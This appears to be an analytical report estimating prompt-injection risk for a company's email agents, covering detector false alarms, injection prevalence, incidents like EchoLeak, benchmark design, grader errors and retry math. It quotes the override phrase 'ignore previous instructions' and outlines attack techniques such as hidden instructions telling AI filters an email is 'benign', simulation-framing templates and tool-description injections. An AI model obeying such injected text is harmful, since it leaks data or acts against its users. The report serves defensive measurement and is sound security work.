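Research on injection detectors mostly falls near the bottom of this table. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its detectors to flag at most 1% of harmless queries, using a sample of 100 queries, which is too small to aim for a much lower rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also reports how many attacks detectors catch at a 1% false alarm rate, because a detector in real use processes far more harmless content than attacks. The 5.7% comes from combined defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which describes it as acceptable for most applications. It would not be acceptable for the company's mail, though it may be for a system that looks up a few documents.

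These detectors look better on test sets than they would in an inbox because attacks make up a much larger share of the test sets. One of the sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 585 harmless items and 432 attacks. If a detector caught 95% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless items, 99% of its alarms would be real on that set, but only 1% would be real in the company's mail. This is one reason to distrust F1, a popular score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Another is that detectors with high F1 scores can be nearly certain that harmless text is an attack when it merely uses the vocabulary of computer security, as *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows.

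False alarms are therefore likely to be concentrated on certain people. A hundred a day averages one per agent every ten days, but agents in the IT department would get many more because their ordinary mail is full of commands and security warnings. Adding a second detector to check the first one's alarms would help less than the company might expect, since both may wrongly flag the same emails.

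Axelsson worried that a single security officer would have too many alarms to read. An agent's safeguards can act without anyone reading the alarm, by withholding the message or asking the user to confirm an action. False alarms then disrupt the users. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work and lost trust in the safeguard among the consequences, and warns that a detector with good overall scores may still block too many legitimate inputs to be usable.

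*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) observes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The company can use the expected loss to choose between the two. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have about 36,500 false alarms a year. Even a detector that caught every attack would prevent only 18 compromises, or one for about every 2,000 false alarms, because 199 out of 200 hostile messages would have failed anyway.

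For the agents that can pay invoices, where the average compromise costs $6,980, such a detector is worth running if a false alarm costs less than about $3.50. For the agents that can only label and summarise, the limit is 10 cents. A false alarm that takes a minute of an employee's time probably costs an amount between these limits, so the company should screen mail only for the agents that can pay invoices. At the 1% false alarm rate common in research, the limit for those agents drops to 35 cents, and the detector might not be worth running for them either.

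## How often do agents in use meet hostile messages?

The calculations for the company with 1,000 agents used an assumed rate of one hostile message in every 10,000 incoming messages. No public source seems to give the real rate for email. Security firms publish examples of hostile emails, and sometimes counts of suspicious ones, but not the share of all mail that contains an injection. At least one group has, however, published a rate for the public web.

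### Web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched.

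An agent's own rate could be very different, because all of those pages were on 285 hosts. An agent might meet dozens of these injections while working through a single affected site, but would meet none if it never visited one. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among these. Injections also tend to persist. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

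To study the injections' purposes, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for instance by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
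| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Some of these are arguably not hostile. A site owner who tells AI systems not to copy a biography is hardly attacking anyone. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with commands such as deleting a database. Those and the attempts to steal data appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all those pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up only one page in 8 million. The prevalence of injections on the web is therefore one in 124,000 if the count includes every kind, and less than one in 8 million if it includes only the most dangerous kinds.

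Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The difference arose partly because the raw responses were too long for some models to process. Commercial models such as GPT followed 5 of 800 injections across all formats.

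The prevalence and the success rate describe roughly the same attacks here, which is rare, so it makes sense to multiply them. For agents that read plain text, about one page in 3.2 million would contain an injection that the model followed. If the company's agents read 100,000 web pages a day, they would meet five or six injections a week and follow about one a month. Most of those would only spoil a summary.

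Even this estimate is probably too high for many agents. At least 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, and an agent whose browser tool discards the headers never reads them. The estimate is also rough because the test used 100 different texts, while a few templates account for most injections on the web.

Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each match was a real injection, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, instructions for better summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Much of the malicious material looked like individual site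 owners' experiments. Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish how many it found, so the rise could mean dozens more pages or thousands.

In March 2026, the security firm Palo Alto Networks published percentages of injections by aim, but no totals. In the data its products collect, 28.6% of injections tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. Destructive commands made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The two studies classified injections differently, but the gap may also reflect their sources, since a security firm's data probably contains more suspicious sites than a general archive does. The ten examples in Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* include financial fraud and the theft of passwords for online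 services. Like Palo Alto Networks' percentages, they show that such attacks exist, but not how common they are.

None of these surveys gives a separate rate for code repositories, which coding agents read constantly.

### Email

The largest published number for email turned out to be a false alarm. Microsoft (2026) searched its customers' mail for invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions from people but not from a model. The search at first also flagged the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches later peaked at 2.37 million.

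Microsoft's researchers looked at a sample of the matches and found no instructions to AI. About 96% of the matches came from one campaign that offered business loans to human readers. The sender had put an invisible character inside words like "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. Anyone who had counted the matches as injections would have reported a sixtyfold rise in a day.

The campaign also shows that the rate of hostile messages depends on where in the mail system somebody counts them. Microsoft's filters flagged over 99% of these messages for other reasons, such as the sender's reputation. If filters did as well against injections, the rate in all incoming mail could be a hundred times the rate in the inboxes that agents read, and the company needs the inbox rate.

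In a separate study, Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. It found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links were typically attached to a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies responsible were real businesses promoting themselves. The count of different prompts doesn't show how many emails contained them, and the method works only if the user clicks the link.

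The email protection company Sublime Security has published a figure that is closer to a share. Its researchers Bertiger and Wescott wrote in May 2026 that the kind of injections that make headlines are "less than 1%", but didn't say of what. The most common injections they see try to persuade an AI mail filter that a phishing email is harmless. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, confirm that these make up almost all the injections Sublime sees.

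Some of them aren't prompt injections in the sense used here. In the two examples Bertiger and Wescott describe, the hidden text is an Adidas newsletter and a passage from a romance novel. Neither contains instructions, and the attacker only hopes to make the email look more like ordinary mail. An email from September 2025, described in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, is a clearer case of prompt injection, because its hidden text contained an instruction for any LLM to classify the email as "benign". But that instruction was also aimed at the filter. If it worked, the phishing email would reach the inbox, where the agent might still ignore it.

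### Documented incidents

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. An attack like this needs only one email to one victim, so it would barely change any measure of how common hostile messages are.

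In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a web page containing 24 prompt injections aimed at any AI system that read it. The page advertised military glasses at a fake discount, and the injections, most of them disguised in different ways, told AI systems that screen adverts to approve it. The attacker needed to write the text only once, however many systems read it. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked.

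By autumn 2026, criminals were adding prompt injections to ordinary email fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed. Each email carried a malicious attachment for the human recipient, plus hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was.

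Later in October, Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that targeted email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails typically went to financial controllers and contained invoices for around $88,000. The sender posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's company. The hidden instructions used the same invisible characters as the loan campaign in February, but this time the characters did spell out a message to an AI. An attacker has to tailor the visible part of such an email to each company but can reuse the hidden part for every recipient.

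An agent may also be more likely to fall for hostile messages when they are rare. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email the author's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. The agent received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the secret. But when it read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. An agent with an ordinary inbox rarely gets such a warning.

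### Why the counts are biased

Searching for known phrases finds only the attacks that use them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the AI to drop its current task, but this was almost inevitable because they had searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The same search would miss persuasive phishing emails like those in Tan and colleagues' test. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. It also leaves out injections in images and many of those in other languages, and it could miss injections that websites show only to visitors that look like AI agents. Google's scan excluded most social media.

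Successful attacks can go unnoticed. An employee who misses a deadline because their agent hid an email may never learn the cause. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. This is decent evidence that successful thefts of money were still rare, since somebody usually notices a missing payment. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that copy or hide information.

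Most organisations that publish these numbers also sell protection, so they have good reason to describe striking attacks but little reason to publish how much harmless mail they searched to find them.

Even an accurate count could soon be out of date, because attackers do more of what is profitable. Google notes that such attacks used to be difficult, and that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. It expects more attacks now that agents are more capable and attackers can automate their work. Bertiger and Wescott expect few attacks on agents that manage mailboxes until such agents are common. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were already developing tools for injecting prompts into agents.

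This means the company can't treat prevalence as fixed while it changes its agents. If it lets the agents pay invoices, it gives attackers a reason to write to them. If a new model is easier to fool, attackers who discover this will send more hostile messages, so the number of compromises will rise faster than the success rate.

### What reporting could add

Laws that require companies to report incidents would mainly help count successful attacks. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, an organisation generally must notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk. This would cover many cases of an agent leaking customer records. But the organisation has to notice the leak first, and it doesn't have to report how many hostile messages the agent had resisted.

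Public incident databases have the same gaps as the reports they collect, and they can add errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in one such database, has an AI-written summary that attributes the planted recommendations to "over 50 companies". Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

Shared data from mail filters would be more useful for estimating prevalence. Security firms already exchange information about attacks. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, passed its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use them to update their products. Firms could also share how many hostile messages they found and how many messages they scanned.

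Microsoft is well placed to publish a rate for email. It already counts other email threats, and estimated that fraudsters posing as business contacts made about 10.7 million attacks in the first quarter of 2026. In July 2026 it began a public preview of a filter that gives suspected prompt injections their own label. Dividing the number of labelled messages by the number scanned would give a first estimate. Microsoft would also need to check a sample of the labelled messages by hand, because another loan campaign could inflate the figure.

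Finding out how many injections the filter misses is much harder. If one in 100,000 unlabelled messages were hostile, someone would have to read about a million messages to find ten hostile ones.

The company can estimate how common hostile messages are from its own traffic, without waiting for Microsoft. Its agents receive about 3 million messages a month. In that time, a good detector would find about 300 hostile messages if one in 10,000 is hostile, or about 24 if they are as rare in email as on the web. Either count would be enough to estimate prevalence to within a factor of two or so, at least for the kinds of attack the detector recognises. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone would also have to sort through about 3,000 harmless messages, which would take perhaps a week. The company would need to repeat the exercise every so often as attackers change what they send.

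## What do existing prompt injection tests count?

The company can use its own mail to estimate how many hostile messages its agents receive, but it will probably take the success rate from somebody else's test. Published rates can differ widely even for a single model. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When they later tried only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the rate was 2.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In a browser test by Anthropic, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

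The highest of these rates is 16 times the lowest, but all of them may be accurate, because the testers counted different outcomes as successes and used different sets of attacks.

### The first benchmarks

AgentDojo, published in 2024, did much to make the ASR a standard measure. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat program Slack. The tester pairs a task from the user with a goal for the attacker, hides an injection in something a tool returns, and runs the agent. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the attack succeeded. The ASR is the share of pairs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

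InjecAgent, from the same year, also tests agents that call tools, and sorts attacks by the kind of harm they cause. WASP (2025) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Testers normally run all three with static attack sets, which are injections written before the tested model runs.

These tests are now largely too easy for the strongest models. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 403 AgentDojo pairs with the injection in a tool's output, and no attack succeeded. When the attack success rate is close to zero for all the leading models, a benchmark can't show which of them is safest. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that good scores on static tests can also give a false sense of security, because the attacks don't adapt to the target.

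### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which anyone can try to break AI agents. Zou describes one, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition, which used 50 agents built on models from ten developers. The agents had to follow more than 100 policies, such as not leaking company data or giving unapproved discounts. In a month, participants held more than 2 million chats and caused 60,000 policy violations. Zou gives the rate as one violation in 25 chats, or 4%, although his rounded totals give about 3%. Every agent violated a policy at least once, so the attack success rate was 100% when counted by agent instead of by chat.

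Some of those violations would be jailbreaks and not compromises, such as a customer talking a sales agent into an unapproved discount.

The ART benchmark that Gray Swan offers alongside the competition has 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time, and the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

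Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. It had 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-calling agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The organisers used four of them in a trial round, which they left out of the reported rates. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack.

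The competition's success rate seems to be a poor estimate of a careful attacker's chance of success, because it counts every draft that participants tried and discarded. A careful attacker would send only the finished message. When the organisers reran attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models, each on the same model it had broken, at least half worked again. So an attacker who has rehearsed on the company's own model, in a similar situation, might succeed about half of the time, even if the competition's rate for that model is 0.5%.

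Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The rounds have produced at least two benchmarks, which are easy to confuse. Dziemian and colleagues built one from the first round, with 2,679 attacks across all 41 scenarios. Anthropic now uses one from early 2026, which has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

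### What the developers publish

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for the 1,130-attack benchmark and for three other tests, which cover coding, computer use and web browsing. For each of those three, it reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds can change how we interpret the share of attempts that succeed. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With the model's reasoning on and the safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so the published rate would have been zero if Anthropic had left that scenario out.

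In the browser test, 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and those successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. No attempts succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

Anthropic has since released newer models, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark. Its November system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

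OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 are likewise shares of attempts. An outside tester found that jailbreaks of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several turns of conversation. VentureBeat has pointed out that OpenAI's system card for that model had no comparable figures. Google's passport-number test counts only leaks of the user's private details.

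The table compares the main tests.

| Test | What the rate counts | Scenarios | Source of the attacks | Runs | Safeguards | How success is judged | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as run by Sakib and colleagues | Pairs of user task and attacker's goal | 175 or 403 pairs, depending on the model | Fixed text from the researchers | 1 per pair and placement | Off in the main test | By a program | Yes |
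| ART competition | Chats, or agents | 50 agents | The public | Participants' choice | Not given | Policy violations; method not given | Not given |
| IPI competition | All attempts | 37 | The public | Participants' choice | Not given | By a program, and usually also a model that scores the reply | For some rates |
| Benchmark of 2,679 attacks | Attacks | 41 | Successful attacks from the competition | 1 per attack | Not given | As in the competition | No |
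| Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | Chance of success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | 28 | Attacks from a later round that worked on several models | Up to 15 attempts | Off for Claude, unknown for others | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, coding | Attempts, and scenarios | 40 | Automated attacker that practised on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Off, then on | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, computer use | Attempts, and scenarios | 14 | Automated attacker that practised on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off, then on | Not given | No |
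| Anthropic, browser | Attempts, and scenarios | 129 | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | Off, then on | By a program | No |

### Attacks that have already worked

To build the larger benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, then ran all of them on every model. Attack success rates rose steeply, from 8.5% in the competition to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had been the most vulnerable model by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) now did worse.

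The results also depend on which models the attacks came from. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark's attacks came from weak models, because participants had broken those more often, and this keeps the attack success rates for the strongest models low. If Dziemian and colleagues had used only the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, every model would have failed roughly half the time or more.

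Participants had also developed some of the attacks against the same models that the benchmark then tested. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus 4.5. Participants had developed 44 of the attacks against that model, and at least half of such attacks worked again, so at least 22 of the 67 probably came from those 44. A model that wasn't in the competition has an advantage because none of the attacks were developed against it.

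Developers can also train defences on some of the attacks. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on that developer's models and on models with public weights for this purpose. It holds back the rest to keep later tests fair, but a good score may still partly reflect training on similar attacks.

The 1,130 attacks in the newer benchmark also worked on several models, but a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. The attacks date from early 2026 and Opus 5 from July, so the participants could not adapt their attacks to it. The 0.2% rate is therefore good evidence that attacks on older models rarely carry over to Opus 5, but much weaker evidence about how often attackers would succeed if they could work on Opus 5 itself.

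### Sixty versions of one attack

Before calculating their rates, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates of attacks on the same model and scenario, so an attack that differed by one character still counted as new. They later searched the successful attacks for near-copies and found a group of 63, all from one participant. These attacks followed a single template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

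Groups like this can change a model's attack success rate in the middle of a competition. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely. Both models would have looked safer if nobody had found those templates.

Suppose a test has 100 attacks, of which 60 are versions of one template. If all 60 versions work on a model and the other 40 attacks fail, the ASR is 60%. If the tester counts the template as a single attack, one attack out of 41 works, and the ASR is 2.4%. Training the model to resist the template would then bring both rates to zero, but the drop is about 25 times as large by the first count.

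Whether to count copied attacks separately or merge them depends on what the count is for. Real attackers copy too, and a few templates account for most of the injections on the web. An estimate of the harm from ordinary hostile messages should therefore include copies, as long as they are about as common in the test as in real traffic. Merging them is better for finding out how many different weaknesses a model has. Dziemian and colleagues say they don't know how best to handle participants who reuse one strategy many times, and they left those attempts in.

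### Where the injection is placed

Before choosing a tool, a model reads a description of what each tool does. If the tool comes from an outside supplier, that description is untrusted input, just as incoming messages are. Sakib and colleagues used AgentDojo to test whether it matters where an injection appears. They put the same text in either a tool's output or its description and changed nothing else.

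For some models, the location of the injected text made a large difference. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% of the time in tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, with attacks succeeding 54.9% of the time in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool outputs but followed about 29% of those in descriptions. A model can therefore resist the attacks in the standard version of AgentDojo and still fail when the tester moves the injected text.

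In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer in one placement was less safe in the other. About half of the pairs would reverse if the two rankings were unrelated, so the ranking based on tool outputs barely helped predict the ranking based on descriptions. Some of the reversals involve models with similar rates and could be due to chance. Sakib and colleagues also ran five of the 13 models on 403 pairs of tasks and goals, but the other eight on only 175. Neither chance nor this difference in tests could explain gaps as large as those for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1.

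Neither placement is more dangerous in general. The average ASR was 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for tool descriptions. For most models, the usual test of tool outputs misses little risk. For the median model, the ASR in its worse placement was only 1.4 percentage points higher than for tool outputs. But the usual test was most misleading for the models that looked safest. Only two of the 13 models had ASRs below 10% for tool outputs, and both exceeded 10% for descriptions.

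The effect of a defence can also depend on where the injection is placed. On a set of banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% when the injection was in a tool's output. When it was in a description, the ASR was 51.1% without this defence and 54.6% with it. Another defence, which hides some of the tools from the agent, stopped every attack in both placements, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

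A stranger who emails the company can't rewrite its tool descriptions, so if email is the only untrusted input, the relevant rates are those for tool outputs. The other rates also matter if the company's agents use tools from outside suppliers.

Success rates also vary by type of agent. In the IPI competition, 4.82% of attempts succeeded against agents that call tools, 3.13% against those that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Not every model followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools, so a test without computer use would have made it look safer.

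### What the attacker wants

A model may resist an injection because it recognises that the text comes from an outsider, or because the requested action is harmful whoever asks for it. A test in which the attacker wants the agent to delete a database measures both kinds of resistance together. If the attacker only wants the agent to add a harmless word to its summary, the test measures almost entirely the first kind, and the attack success rate will probably be higher.

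The goal also has to be something the user would object to, or completing it isn't a compromise. Jailbreak research shows how easily testers can get this wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier study's 160 requests, which were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Many of the requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category.

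Dziemian and colleagues chose goals that were clearly bad for the user but related to the agent's task. For example, an attack might try to make a coding agent insert a security hole while fixing a bug. An agent is probably easier to trick into an action that fits its task than into an unrelated one, but they left measuring this effect to future work. Sakib and colleagues found that the differences between models depended even more on the attacker's goal than on where the injected text appeared. This is another reason for the company to test each goal separately.

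### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

A program can reliably check whether an agent sent a particular email. Some definitions of success also require a judgement about the agent's reply, which testers usually leave to another AI model. In most scenarios in the IPI competition, a model judged whether the reply hid the harmful action. It scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the attack counted only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on these attacks.

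The requirement to hide the action lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply satisfied the judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply satisfied the judge in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its published 0.5% implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's published rate is 17 times as high as Opus 4.5's, but its rate of harmful actions is only about eight times as high. The rates for actions are the better measure for a company that wants to know how often its agents do something unauthorised.

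Automatic graders can also be wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. They graded the results in three ways: by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success; with a classifier trained on human preferences; and with a language model given detailed instructions.

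One jailbreak method was to translate the request into a less common language, such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the model grader. It was the best of the eight methods by the first two measures and the worst by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any harmful help.

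The classifier was sometimes stricter than the model grader. A method that wraps the request in a science-fiction story never succeeded according to the classifier, but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the model grader. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the model grader against careful human labels, so they don't claim it was right. They also sent one model each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, and the model grader found one for 50% of them. A rough check by hand gave 42%, which is some evidence for preferring the model grader.

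Prompt injection tests are less exposed to errors this large, because a program can usually check the agent's actions. When the true success rate is very low, however, even a good grader can distort it. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

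measured rate = ta + f(1 − a)

Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 0.5% of the time, and the grader recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are failed attacks. If the developer makes the agent ten times as robust, the measured rate falls only to about 1.0%. A tester can remove these errors by having people check every recorded success, which takes little time when there are few.

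Graders can also make different mistakes on different models. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half of the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from both. But it more often mistakes failed attacks for successes on the second model, so the measured success rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. In one real study, graders often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for a successful attack, which rarely happened with other models.

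### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing the two rates. First, the rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The result wouldn't show which drug was better, however many patients took part. Second, each rate has to measure its quantity accurately, which depends on the choice of attacks and on the grader.

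They found that published jailbreak research often fails the first condition. One study reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. It counted the new method as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful (a separate scoring model picked the most promising one). That many chances would raise any method's success rate, and the older method had only one reply.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods reversed when both were allowed the same number of tries. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 tries, while the science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both had up to five tries, rewriting succeeded 16% of the time and the story 66%. The rewriting method also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

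A fair comparison of models on prompt injection needs the same attacks and placements, number of attempts, safeguards and definition of success. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol comes fairly close. The same 1,130 attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against Sol. Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards, but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped the other models, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Training on earlier attacks from the competition might explain part of it.

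Two tests can produce similar rates for one model but rank several models differently. On a single attempt, attacks against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's test and 3.77% in OpenAI's. But in OpenAI's test, attacks succeeded least often against Luna, slightly more often against Terra and most often against Sol. The order was reversed in Anthropic's test, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

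OpenAI's differences are small and could be due to chance, while Anthropic's are large, so Sol is probably the safest of the three against attacks like those in the benchmark. But the company's mail may contain quite different attacks, so it would do better to choose a model for its 1,000 agents by testing all three in its own email system, with the tools and safeguards it plans to use and the kinds of hostile message it has found in its inboxes.

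## How does risk grow when an attacker tries again?

Most of the tests in the last section measure how often a single attempt succeeds. But hostile messages cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker whose first message fails will probably send another. ASR@k accounts for these retries by measuring the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

People often estimate ASR@k from p, the success rate for a single attempt, with the formula behind Verizon's estimate for phishing emails. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives

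ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.5%, meaning the agent resists 199 out of 200 hostile messages on average, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 4.9% after ten attempts, 39% after 100, 63% after 200 and 99.3% after 1,000.

Besides independence, the formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, with the same p. In most published tests, some scenarios are far more vulnerable than others, so the formula overestimates ASR@k, sometimes by a factor of nine.

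### Sending the same message again

Whether attempts are independent depends partly on what the attacker sends. Suppose attacks on a scenario succeed 10% of the time on average. That could mean every message has a 10% chance of working each time an agent reads it, or that one message in ten always works and the other nine never do.

An attacker who sends ten different messages has about a 65% chance of at least one success, whether the outcome depends on luck or on the wording. An attacker who sends one message ten times has the same chance if the outcome depends on luck, but only a 10% chance if it depends on the wording.

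Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Jia and colleagues found that rerunning the same episode sometimes changed the outcome but usually didn't. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo with five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

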